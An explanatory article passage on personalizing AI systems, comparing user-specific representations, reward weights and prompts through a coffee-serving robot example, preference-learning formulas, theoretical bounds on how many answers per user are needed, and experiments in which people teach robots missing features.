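# Personalizing AI systems through representations, rewards or prompts

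## Three places to fit a system to a person

Personalizing an AI system means making its behaviour depend on who is using it. A language model might give one person short answers and another long ones. A robot arm might keep further from one owner's belongings than from another's. The usual way of training such systems on human judgements produces a single standard of good behaviour for everybody, and personalization is meant to improve on this. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the aim as finding, for each user, the policy (the rule by which the system chooses its outputs) whose responses best satisfy that user's preferences.

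Designers can fit a system to a person in three main ways. They can change its representations, the reward it optimizes, or the text in its prompt.

### A robot that carries coffee

A robot arm carrying coffee is a common example in this literature. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that brings a mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby, ready to push the arm if it tilts the mug or carries it too high.

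Suppose such a robot serves three people in one office. Ana keeps a laptop on the table and does not want the robot to carry coffee over it, but the robot does not measure where the laptop is. Ben cares about speed and a level cup, which the robot already measures, and he is in enough of a hurry to accept some risk of a spill. Chloe types an instruction: "Come round by the window, and never from behind me."

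Ana's complaint is about the robot's *representation*, the internal description of a situation (or of a person) on which a system bases its judgements and actions. The robot's sensors deliver joint angles, camera images and object positions, far more than the task needs. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats a representation as a function that turns this stream of observations into something smaller and more useful. The result can be a list of *features*, each a measurable aspect of the situation. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a feature takes a value between 0 and 1, and the laptop feature depends only on horizontal distance, so lifting the cup higher over the laptop does not help. The result can also be an embedding, a vector whose entries a neural network learns jointly and which need not mean anything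 to a person individually.

An *abstraction* is a description that keeps only what matters for the task. People seem to use abstractions routinely. For example, someone watching their coffee arrive pays attention to the tilt of the mug and ignores its colour.

Ben's complaint is about the *reward*, the behaviour score that the system tries to maximize. He agrees with what the robot measures but not with how much weight it gives each measurement.

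### The linear reward

The simplest way to write all this down is a linear reward:

$$R_u(x) = w_u \cdot \phi(x)$$

Here $x$ is a path the arm could take, $\phi(x)$ lists the feature values for that path, and $w_u$ lists the weights for user $u$. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Losey and colleagues use this form and add a term that penalizes the person's effort, because a good robot should not need to be pushed.

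Suppose paths are scored on two features, speed and steadiness. The fast path A has the values (0.9, 0.4) and the careful path B has (0.4, 0.9). Ben's weights are (4, 2), so A scores 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 4.4 and B scores 3.4. Ana's weights are (2, 4), so A scores 3.4 and B scores 4.4. The reward approach to personalization works this way, using the same features for everyone and changing only the weights $w_u$.

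Another path, C, is exactly as fast and steady as B but goes around the laptop instead of over it. With these two features, $\phi(B) = \phi(C)$, so B and C earn the same reward whatever the weights, and no reweighting can express what Ana wants. The representation approach adds the entry that $\phi$ is missing. In the method of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, the robot first estimates how well its existing features explain a person's push. If they explain it badly, the robot asks the person to guide the arm from above the laptop outwards a few times, learns a new feature from those movements, and appends it to $\phi$ with a weight of zero. It then uses the original push to adjust the weight.

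Chloe's sentence enters as extra input beside $x$ and edits neither symbol directly. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to infer from the words what to attend to and how much it matters. One could write this as $R(x, c_u)$, where $c_u$ is the text for user $u$. Inside the model, the words may act like a new feature, a new set of weights, or both, and the method doesn't determine which.

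Users of language assistants rarely type such text each time. The system may store a *written profile*, a description of the user in ordinary language, and add it to the prompt. Or it may use *memory*, information about the user that it saves and reuses in later conversations. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted persistent memory.

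*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes a typical reward model for language in the same linear form, as a weight vector multiplied by a vector of features. Here the features are an embedding of the prompt and response that a large language model computes, rather than features an engineer writes by hand, such as "distance from laptop". *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls a shared representation with a separate linear part for each user the standard model in the personalization literature. Factored reward models fit this description because they give each user a small set of weights on shared features.

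### Learning a reward from comparisons

Ben cannot tell the robot that his weights are 4 and 2, but he can look at two paths and say which he prefers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method based on such choices. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. The system fitted a reward function to their choices while it trained a policy to maximize that reward.

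The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of pairwise contests:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

For Ben the rewards are 4.4 and 3.4. The formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so he should pick the fast path roughly 73 times in 100. Ana should pick it about 27 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. To learn a person's weights, the system adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit that person's choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make slips even when one option is plainly better. That would lower Ben's 73% to about 71% and keep every prediction at or below 95%, however large the gap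 in reward.

Comparisons give information only about the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to both of Ben's rewards leaves the probability at 0.73. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the learned rewards can therefore end up on very different scales for different users, which makes it harder to train one policy on all of them.

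A second weakness is that a single reward fitted to several people can hide their differences, which is why rewards are fitted to individuals. Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same question equally often and the system keeps one set of weights for both. Between them they choose each path half the time. The weights (3, 3) fit that split perfectly and give both A and B a reward of 3.9, so the robot rates the paths equally even though each user clearly prefers one. Poddar and colleagues describe the same problem with language, where some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones, and a single reward model rates the two as equally good.

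### Overlapping categories

Many published methods fit more than one of the three approaches. In the remedy that Poddar and colleagues propose, an encoder network infers a vector $z$ from a handful of one person's comparisons. The reward model takes $z$ as an additional input, so the reward for a situation $s$ becomes $r(s, z)$. The vector is a *user embedding*, a list of numbers that a system learns or infers for one user and feeds to a model. Ideally, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes it, people with similar preferences get vectors that lie close together. This personalized reward model therefore uses a representation of the user, as do many other methods called "personalized reward models".

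The three places overlap in other ways too. Wang and colleagues sort personalized reward models into those that read the user's past comparisons as text in the prompt, those that compress them into an embedding, and those that adjust the model's parameters for each user. A user embedding can also be used without a reward. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), the embedding goes directly into the language model that writes the reply. All users share two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, that modify the model's weights, and each user's embedding, $z_u$, scales each component of that change in the product $B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A$.

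It is therefore more useful to compare methods by what differs between two users, and where in the computation that difference enters, than by their labels. *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by where the difference enters, which it calls the interface. Its own method introduces the difference at yet another point, by adding a direction, computed from the user's history, to the language model's internal activations as the model writes.

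| Method | What differs between two users | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| New feature taught by hand (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues) | An entry in $\phi$ | The representation of the situation |
| Weights learned from pushes (Losey and colleagues) | $w_u$ | The reward |
| Inferred user vector (Poddar and colleagues) | $z$ | The reward model's input |
| Inferred user vector (Chen and colleagues) | $z_u$ | The language model's weights |
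| Steering (Du and colleagues) | A direction built from the user's history | The language model's activations |
| Written profile | Text | The language model's prompt |

Even a correct entry in such a table describes only how information about a user enters a computation, not whether it has the right effect on the result. Wang and colleagues took reward models that are given a user's past comparisons in the prompt and swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected", so that the history described a person with the opposite tastes. On average, only 14.05% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the examples, since their accuracy on the training data was far higher with them than without, but their predictions mostly didn't depend on which response the person had liked.

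### What people share and what is particular to one

A representation can fit people in general or one particular person, and much of the research concerns people in general. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Much of the machine-learning work it surveys compares a model with human judgements, such as how similar two pictures look. A model that does well on such a test has learned something about how people see, but it may have learned nothing about any particular person.

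Muttenthaler and colleagues trace the question of whether people like Ana and Ben share a representation to John Locke, who wondered whether one could ever find out that two people see colours differently. Psychologists have a partial answer in individual-differences scaling, a statistical technique that places objects in one common space and stretches its dimensions by different amounts for each person. The linear reward is similar, with its common $\phi$ and personal $w_u$.

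For a robot with several users, Bobu, Peng and colleagues list three options: build one representation that contains everything any of the users cares about, build a separate one for each user, or build the common one and then specialize it. In the running example, the first option puts the distance from the laptop in everybody's $\phi$, so Ana and Ben differ in the weight they give it, which is zero for Ben, rather than in their features. Whether a preference counts as a matter of representation or of reward thus depends partly on what the shared representation already contains. A long shared list also gives the robot more irrelevant features to rely on by mistake, since some of them will happen to accompany good behaviour in the training data.

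The distinction also matters for interpreting results. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, a large set of people's choices between language-model responses, their model predicted unseen choices about 3 percentage points better than a standard reward model did. When they set every personal deviation to zero, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise, so all of the gain came from modeling the population's common preferences better.

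The same method did recover strong individual preferences when the researchers planted them in artificial data, so the null result isn't simply due to a faulty method, though the method could still have missed weaker preferences or ones encoded differently. A "personalized" model can therefore beat an ordinary one without any of the improvement being specific to the user. The cleanest check is to score a user's choices with another user's weights and see whether the results get worse.

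### Four questions for the evidence

A personalized system should generalize to new situations and, just as importantly, to new people. Ana's robot should still avoid her laptop when she moves it tomorrow. The usual test for new people uses *held-out users*, whose data played no part in training the shared components, to check that the method hasn't just memorized the people it trained on.

Personalization methods differ in how much data they need from each user. Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions are often too few to learn much from, and Du and colleagues say that new or infrequent users often have fewer than ten. This scarcity has led to interest in *few-shot adaptation*, which fits a system to a new user from a handful of examples or answers. A prompt takes effect immediately, but separate parameters for each user have to be fitted, and with so little data they tend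 to fit chance patterns.

When a prompt contains personal records, every request sends them in readable form to the service that runs the model. A vector that predicts a user's choices must also contain information about that user, even though nobody can read it at a glance. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that information an outsider could extract.

**Do mistaken beliefs persist?** When Ana pushes the robot arm away from her laptop, she may also tilt the cup by accident. A robot that treats every aspect of the push as deliberate will conclude that she does not mind spills. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and they reduce it by updating only the one feature most correlated with the correction. If the robot still learns the wrong preference, it will keep acting on it on later days. Ana could delete "does not mind spills" from a written profile if she could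 see it. If the error were stored in a hidden vector instead, she would have to notice the spills and correct the robot by pushing the arm again.

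## Formal results on what a representation allows a system to learn

No reweighting could solve the problem of Ana's laptop. Theorists have formalized this problem using measures of how well a system's representation matches a person's. They have also derived bounds on how many answers a system needs once the match is good.

### Measuring how well two representations match

Bobu, Peng and colleagues consider a person who judges a situation through a representation $\phi_H$ and a robot that judges it through $\phi_R$. The two never receive the same input, since eyes and depth cameras deliver different things, so the person's observations $o_H$ and the robot's observations $o_R$ are separate records of the same sequence of states $s$. The alignment between the representations is

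$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The matrix $F$ translates the robot's description into the person's. The squared term is the translation error in one situation, the sum adds up the errors over all situations, and the minimum means that the best possible $F$ is used. The minus sign makes a smaller error count as higher alignment. The last term lowers the alignment score by $\lambda$, which the designer chooses, for every entry in the robot's representation.

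The formula is based on four requirements. The representation should capture everything that matters to the person, which the error term measures. It should contain nothing irrelevant, so the formula adds a penalty for each entry. Teaching it should take people little time, so the formula allows only linear translators. A large neural network could perhaps extract a person's features from raw camera images, but people would first have to label a great many images. Finally, people should be able to understand the representation. The formula has no term for this requirement. The argument is that a robot with a good translator can show people situations labelled with its translation, and they can spot the mistakes.

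Restricting $F$ to linear maps also connects the formula to the rewards the robot can express. If the translation is perfect, so that $\phi_H = F^\top\phi_R$, then any reward that is linear in the person's features is also linear in the robot's, because $w\cdot F^\top\phi_R = (Fw)\cdot\phi_R$. The robot can then express any linear reward the person might hold, including rewards for tasks nobody has taught it yet.

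Bobu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge having no practical method for maximizing the formula, because it requires $\phi_H$, the representation in a person's head. So far, the formula has served mainly as a standard for comparing methods.

### A missing feature

Suppose a robot can reach Ana by two routes. Route A has length 4 and passes over her laptop, while route B has length 6 and avoids it. Ana picks B. If the robot measures only length, it must infer that she prefers longer routes, and it will take the longer route even when there is no laptop to avoid.

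The robot now has a second feature, which equals 1 if the route passes over a laptop and 0 otherwise. Ana's weights are −1 for length and −5 for the laptop. The table compares her rewards with those of a robot that uses only length, with a weight of +1.5.

| Room | Route | Length | Over laptop | Ana's reward | Length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With laptop | A | 4 | 1 | −9 | 6 |
| With laptop | B | 6 | 0 | −6 | 9 |
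| Without laptop | Short | 4 | 0 | −4 | 6 |
| Without laptop | Long | 6 | 0 | −6 | 9 |

In the room with the laptop, both columns put B ahead by 3, so under the Bradley-Terry model both predict that Ana picks B about 95% of the time. The wrong model fits her choices there as well as the right one, and more choices from that room only make the robot more confident in its mistake. In the other room, Ana would take the short route about 88% of the time, but the length-only robot predicts that she would take the long one 95% of the time.

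More varied data helps only partly. If Ana answers equally often in both rooms, the best single weight on length drops to about 0.07. The robot no longer infers that she loves long routes, but it now gives length almost no weight in either room. But some robots can use the poor fit to detect that a feature is missing.

The alignment formula also captures the problem. In the room with the laptop, the best linear prediction of the laptop feature from length alone has a squared error of about 0.69, so the length-only robot scores −0.69 − $\lambda$. With both features, the error is zero and the score is −2$\lambda$, which is better whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.69. Adding a third feature for the colour of the mug would lower the score to −3$\lambda$.

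One weakness of the formula is that it treats all of the person's features alike. Missing the laptop costs 0.69 whether Ana's weight on it is −5 or −0.05. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define a quantity that does take the weights into account. Their learner receives $A\phi$ in place of the true features $\phi$, where the matrix $A$ may drop some features or mix them together. The *teaching risk* is

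$$\rho(A;w^*) = \max_{v\in\ker A,\ \lVert v\rVert\le 1} w^*\cdot v$$

Here $w^*$ is the person's true weight vector, scaled to length 1, and $\ker A$ contains every change in the features that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk is therefore the size of the part of $w^*$ that lies in $\ker A$. For the length-only robot, it is 5/√26, or about 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. If the laptop weight were −0.05, the risk would be about 0.05, and the missing feature would hardly matter.

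A theorem by Haug and colleagues connects this number to behaviour. Suppose a learner imitates a teacher until their feature totals, as the learner sees them, differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Then the gap between their true rewards is less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A;w^*)\cdot D_\mu$$

where $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales anything the learner can see, and $D_\mu$ is the largest possible difference between the feature totals of two policies. Better imitation shrinks $\varepsilon$, but the part of the bound that contains the teaching risk stays where it is.

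They also prove that with any positive teaching risk, the policy that is best under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof requires a smooth continuum of possible behaviours, because with only two routes, as in the example, a wrong reward can still select the right one. When routes vary continuously, the best one balances length against distance from the laptop at an exact rate, and a robot that ranks routes by length alone will always prefer one that is a little shorter or a little longer.

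A perfect demonstration can even mislead the learner. In one of their examples, five cells in a row have rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. If the teacher heads straight for the right end, the learner can't distinguish this from heading left, which is the worst thing it could do. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right neighbour collects less reward, but limits how badly the learner can misinterpret the demonstration. Ana can't know that she should teach this way unless she knows what her robot fails to measure.

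### Inferring goals from people with mistaken beliefs

People also act on beliefs about what their actions will do, and a system that ignores those beliefs can misread their goals even if its features are complete. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system works out somebody's reward from their behaviour. The standard calculation is

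$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)$$

where $\zeta$ is the observed path and $R$ a candidate reward. To find the probability of the path, the system works out how somebody with reward $R$ would plan, on the assumption that this person knows the true rules of the environment, $T$. People often plan with a simplified picture instead, which psychologists call a *construal*. Rane and colleagues therefore infer the reward and the construal $\tilde T$ together:

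$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

For each pair of candidate reward and construal, the system solves the planning problem as though the construal were true. It then multiplies the probabilities of the observed steps under the resulting plan and weights the product by the pair's prior probability.

The test case is a walker, Alice, who crosses a grid city to reach a bakery (a pink square) or a fast-food restaurant (a yellow square). Buildings are blocks of three by three cells, and some contain a walkable light-blue notch. A walker who overlooks the notches treats every building as solid. In two of the three grids, Alice can reach the bakery only through a notch.

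A simulated Alice who preferred the bakery but overlooked the notches went to the restaurant twice and the bakery once. The reward-only system confidently inferred that she preferred the restaurant, while the joint system correctly inferred that she preferred the bakery. Her one visit to the bakery distinguished the two explanations, because someone who preferred the restaurant would have had no reason to go there, while someone who preferred the bakery and overlooked the notches would have taken all three paths. If every grid had sealed off the bakery, her paths would have been the same whatever she preferred, and the joint system would have had to rely on its prior. Joint inference therefore needs situations in which a person's preferences affect their behavior despite the mistaken belief.

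This was the only one of four scenarios in which joint inference clearly performed better. When the walker understood the notches, the two systems performed equally well.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker knew and preferred. In the hard scenario, 70% inferred the preference correctly, compared with at least 98% in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint system's and at 0.757 with the reward-only system's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not notice the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The study shows that people can reason about construals after a strong hint, but does not establish how often they do so unprompted.

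A bound that Rane and colleagues take from earlier work limits how much reward a system can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the largest disagreement between the true rules and the person's understanding of them. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the multiplier in front is 90 times the largest reward, and with $\gamma$ = 0.99 it is 9,900 times. In long tasks, a small misunderstanding can therefore cause a large loss, although the bound is a worst case and typical losses may be far smaller.

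In practice, it is hard to list the candidate construals. The experiment needed only two, and the researchers knew both. An assistant that sees someone not claiming a benefit they are entitled to would have to consider that the person may never have heard of it, along with countless other things the person may not know.

### Rescaling features and reweighting rewards

Features, weights and construals all shape the same choices, so one may doubt that "representation" and "reward" are separate places to personalize at all. For the simplest kind of personal representation, the doubt is justified. Suppose all users share the weights $w$, and each user $u$ has a vector $m_u$ that stretches or shrinks the shared features. Then

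$$w\cdot(m_u\circ\phi) = (m_u\circ w)\cdot\phi$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. With shared weights of (−1, −1) and a personal stretch of (1, 5), route A scores −4 − 5 = −9, exactly what Ana's weights of (−1, −5) gave. No record of her choices could show whether the laptop looms five times larger in her mind or whether she minds it five times as much.

The formal measures also don't distinguish a personal scaling of features from personal weights on them. The translator $F$ in the alignment formula can undo any scaling, and the teaching risk stays at zero because scaling removes no features. A method that learns the scaling and a method that learns the weights can express exactly the same linear rewards, even if their papers describe them differently.

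The equivalence breaks down when $\phi$ lacks a feature, because no weight can restore it. A personal abstraction that only drops features from $\phi$ is still equivalent to a set of weights, because stretching a feature by zero for one user has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

Nonlinear preferences look like a separate case, but they often reduce to missing features. Imagine one user who wants replies of about 200 words and another who wants about 500. If length is the only feature, a linear reward can only favour longer replies or shorter ones. Now score a reply of length $L$ by its squared distance from the user's ideal length $a$:

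$$-(L-a)^2 = -L^2 + 2aL - a^2$$

The $L^2$ term is the same for every user, and $a^2$ cancels whenever the system compares two replies for one user. Only the weight of $2a$ on length is personal. Once $L^2$ is among the shared features, the two users differ just in how they weight the features. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra for a reward model that places each user at an ideal point in a space with many dimensions.

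Beliefs about actions are a more persistent exception. A system could explain Alice's walks by giving the restaurant a higher reward, and would predict them well as long as she overlooked the notches. Once someone pointed them out, she would start going to the bakery, even though her tastes had not changed. A system that had inferred her construal could predict this change, but one that had only adjusted its estimate of her rewards would have to learn her preferences again.

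Finally, two methods that can express the same rewards may learn different ones from ten answers. Many training methods keep weights small by penalizing their squares. To make the laptop count for 5, the robot needs a weight of 5 on the original feature, at a penalty of 25, but only a weight of 1 on the stretched feature, at a penalty of 1. When there are few answers, the penalty outweighs the evidence from them and a robot with the original feature underrates the laptop, though the difference fades with thousands of answers. The bound of Haug and colleagues has a similar effect, since shrinking a visible feature lowers $\sigma(A)$ and so magnifies any given imitation error.

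### What text can supply

A written instruction can name something that nobody built in as a feature, but the model still has to work out what the instruction refers to. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, analyse assistants whose language model stays fixed while the software around it, such as memory, prompts and checking programs, adapts to the user. They divide an assistant's shortfall into three parts: *approximation error*, which remains even with the best possible setup of a given kind; *generalization error*, from learning on limited interaction; and *optimization error*, from an update procedure that fails to find the best setup for the data it has. Ana's missing feature causes approximation error, so more data does not remove it.

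Gan and colleagues measured how often an assistant running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, violated preferences that a program could check. Without any information about the user, the assistant never followed the preference for signing text messages with the user's first name. Adding one sentence to the prompt eliminated these violations, and another sentence cut violations of a format for payment notes from 100% to 7%. Stating preferences in the prompt worked much less well when they required computation or inference. The assistant still failed to keep a correct running total of payments to a recipient in 44% of cases, and failed to choose the user's usual payment card in 78%.

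Context from the user's history lowered the failures on running totals to 22%, and a simple program that rejected wrong totals and made the model try again eliminated them. A more capable model would presumably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so these percentages apply to this model and don't establish a fixed limit of text. But no model could identify the user's habitual card without access to past payments, because the assistant has to infer the card from them.

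### How many answers a shared representation saves

Once a representation contains what matters, the remaining problem is how many questions each user must answer. Sharing features across users helps because it leaves fewer parameters to estimate. Suppose a language model describes each response with $d$ = 4,096 numbers. Fitting a separate weight on each number for each of 1,000 users requires estimating about 4.1 million parameters. If the system instead learns $k$ = 10 shared features and fits ten weights per user, it estimates about 51,000 parameters, and each new user adds only ten.

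Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, turn this saving into a guarantee. With $N$ users who each answer $N_p$ comparisons, the reward that a user loses relative to the best policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and leaving out constants and a regularization term, at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{k\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N N_p}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{N_p}}$$

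The fraction with $N N_p$ in the denominator comes from learning the shared features, and answers from every user help reduce it. It grows with $\mathcal N$, a measure of how many distinct reward models the system has to choose among. The fraction with only $N_p$ in the denominator comes from learning one user's weights, so only that user's answers reduce it. $C$ is large when little of what a good policy would write resembles the compared responses.

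The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Every user's true reward is a weighted sum of the same $k$ features.
- The users' weights are spread over all $k$ directions.
- Any two representations that predict nearly the same rewards are nearly the same up to a rotation.
- There is enough data for the correlations between features in the sample to lie close to the true ones.

For a new user, Park and colleagues freeze the shared features and obtain almost the same bound, with $\log(1/\delta)$ replacing $\log(N/\delta)$ in the personal part. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do better than a multiple of $\sqrt{k/N_p}$. At this rate, halving a user's loss requires four times as many answers from that user, no matter how many other people have contributed.

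In PAL each user is a mixture of $K$ prototypes, with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user who answers $m$ comparisons, the excess error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the embedding and $N$ the number of training users. A newcomer thus needs a number of answers on the order of $K$. For people in the training data, earlier theory required about $D$ answers each, and PAL lowers this to about $K$ once there are at least $D^2$ users. With an embedding of 768 numbers, $D^2$ is about 590,000 users, far more than most preference datasets contain. Since the bound is an upper limit, PAL may work with fewer, but then the evidence has to come from experiments. The theorems also assume a linear map and items spread evenly over a sphere, which real responses are not.

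In this bound, more answers from a newcomer cannot make up for too few training users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, isolate the reason. They take a fixed model and bound the difference between its average error on the data and its true error across the population, when $m$ raters give $n$ answers each:

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln(2/\delta)$$

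$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the error varies from answer to answer for one rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average error varies from rater to rater. Extra answers per rater reduce only the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$. Suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01, and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 100 raters and ten answers each, the bound is about 0.047, and with infinitely many answers from the same 100 raters it is still 0.042. Collecting 1,000 answers from 1,000 different raters lowers the bound to 0.020.

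Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget, it is best to collect only one answer from each rater. This advice does not directly apply to methods that fit separate weights for every rater, because one answer cannot determine, for example, ten weights. These methods probably need many raters who each answer at least a few questions. Barreto and colleagues also analyze a population in which everyone agrees. In that case, a personalized model cannot achieve a lower error than an ordinary one, and it generally needs more data to do equally well because it is more flexible.

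All these savings depend on users sharing a structure. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives a related bound for users who share one only approximately. The bound includes the squared distance between a user's true parameters and the version of them that fits the shared structure, which more users or answers do not reduce. PAL has a similar limit. If its prototypes represent preferences for replies of 100 and 300 words, a mixture can represent any preferred length between the two, but a new user who wants 600 words gets 300 at best. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for people outside the range of its prototypes and suggest adding new prototypes over time.

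### When the training users are too alike

Without Park and colleagues' assumption that users' weights point in many directions, a system can learn a representation that fits every training user but fails for a new one. In the coffee example, the values for speed and steadiness are (0.9, 0.4) for path A and (0.4, 0.9) for path B. If every training user is like Ben, with weights (4, 2), a system might wrongly learn to describe path B as (0.6, 0.5). Ben's reward for B is still 3.4, so no answer from anybody like him exposes the error. When Ana arrives with weights (2, 4), the system calculates her reward for B as 3.2 instead of 4.4. That is below her 3.4 for path A, so the robot takes the wrong path even though it has her weights exactly right.

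Enoch Kang's *Personalized Alignment Revisited* centres its theory on a condition called *decision-relevant user diversity*. The condition requires that any error in the representation large enough to change somebody's best response also change some users' rewards enough to show up in their answers. It holds whenever the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_u\lambda_u^\top]$, the average over users of each weight vector $\lambda_u$ multiplied by its own transpose, has full rank, meaning that the users' weights together span every direction of the representation. A population in which every user has Ben's weights fails this test, and adding Ana is enough to pass it.

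Kang measures success by *regret*, the total reward lost when the system's top-ranked response is not the user's best one. With diversity, a simple learner that refits its model after every answer keeps its total regret below a fixed constant, however long it runs. Regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class if diversity is missing. Kang therefore describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient. For data collected in advance, the number of answers needed to bring the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

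The claim that diversity is necessary needs a caveat, because the theorems' background conditions appear to exclude the failure that the lower bound describes. The theorems concern a fixed, finite set of users. They assume that the candidate models form a compact, continuous family that contains the true model, and that every user's best response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. A representation error that cannot be detected from any user's answers changes none of those users' rewards, so it changes none of their best responses. Given the minimum margin, an error that is almost impossible to detect cannot change them either. The theorem for data collected in advance assumes only these conditions, not diversity. The case for diversity is clearer for newcomers like Ana, whom Park and colleagues' theorems cover but Kang's do not.

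The minimum margin also explains why Kang's rates are much better than the $\sqrt{k/N_p}$ of Park and colleagues. If the best response is always better by a clear margin, a roughly correct reward estimate is enough to rank it first, after which the system loses nothing, whereas if near-ties are common, the system has to keep refining its estimate. Kang acknowledges that annotators often disagree in real preference data and that close comparisons may be unreliable, and treats the margin as a way to ignore differences too small to matter.

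A constant bound on regret can still be large. Kang simulated ten users with ten-dimensional weights that satisfied the diversity condition, and ran the learner once at each of three settings for 400,000 rounds. Total regret levelled off early in all three runs. In the run where mistakes stopped soonest, the learner made its last mistake after about 103,000 rounds, when each simulated user had answered roughly 10,000 comparisons.

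## Experiments in which people teach robots what matters

Few people would answer 10,000 comparison questions to improve how a robot serves coffee. Robotics researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each minute of teaching, mostly by asking people directly about the representation instead of inferring it from their judgements of whole tasks.

### How a robot detects a missing feature

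Before a robot can ask about a missing feature, it has to detect that one is missing. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the method that gave the robot a laptop feature in the running example, does this with the *Boltzmann model* of noisy human choice. In this model, a person picks path $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau\mid w,\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta R_w(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta R_w(\tau')}}$$

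where the sum covers every path the person could have picked. The number $\beta$ controls how closely choices follow the reward. At $\beta$ = 0 all paths are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best one. With two paths and $\beta$ = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Researchers typically fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues estimate it and treat it as a measure of how well the robot's features explain what the person does. The robot keeps a joint belief about the weights and $\beta$ and updates it after every correction. If the estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot infers that it lacks a feature.

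Suppose Ana can choose between path A, which scores (0.9, 0.4) for speed and steadiness, path B, which scores (0.4, 0.9), and a new path D, which goes round the laptop and scores (0.65, 0.65). D's scores are halfway between those of A and B, so its reward is the average of theirs whatever the weights are. With Ben's weights (4, 2), the model gives D a probability of 31% at $\beta$ = 1 and 8% at $\beta$ = 5. No weights can raise it above one in three, the probability under random choice, so every time Ana picks D, the robot's belief shifts towards a low $\beta$.

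The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A clumsy push also lowers $\beta$, so the robot may ask Ana to teach a feature that does not exist. The test would miss the problem in the length-only robot described earlier, because that robot's wrong weight explained Ana's choices perfectly well.

### Learning the feature from traces

When the estimate is too low, the robot asks for *feature traces*, which are guided movements like the one Ana made outwards from above the laptop. The person doesn't have to give any numbers, because the robot assumes only that the feature weakens along the movement, with some noise.

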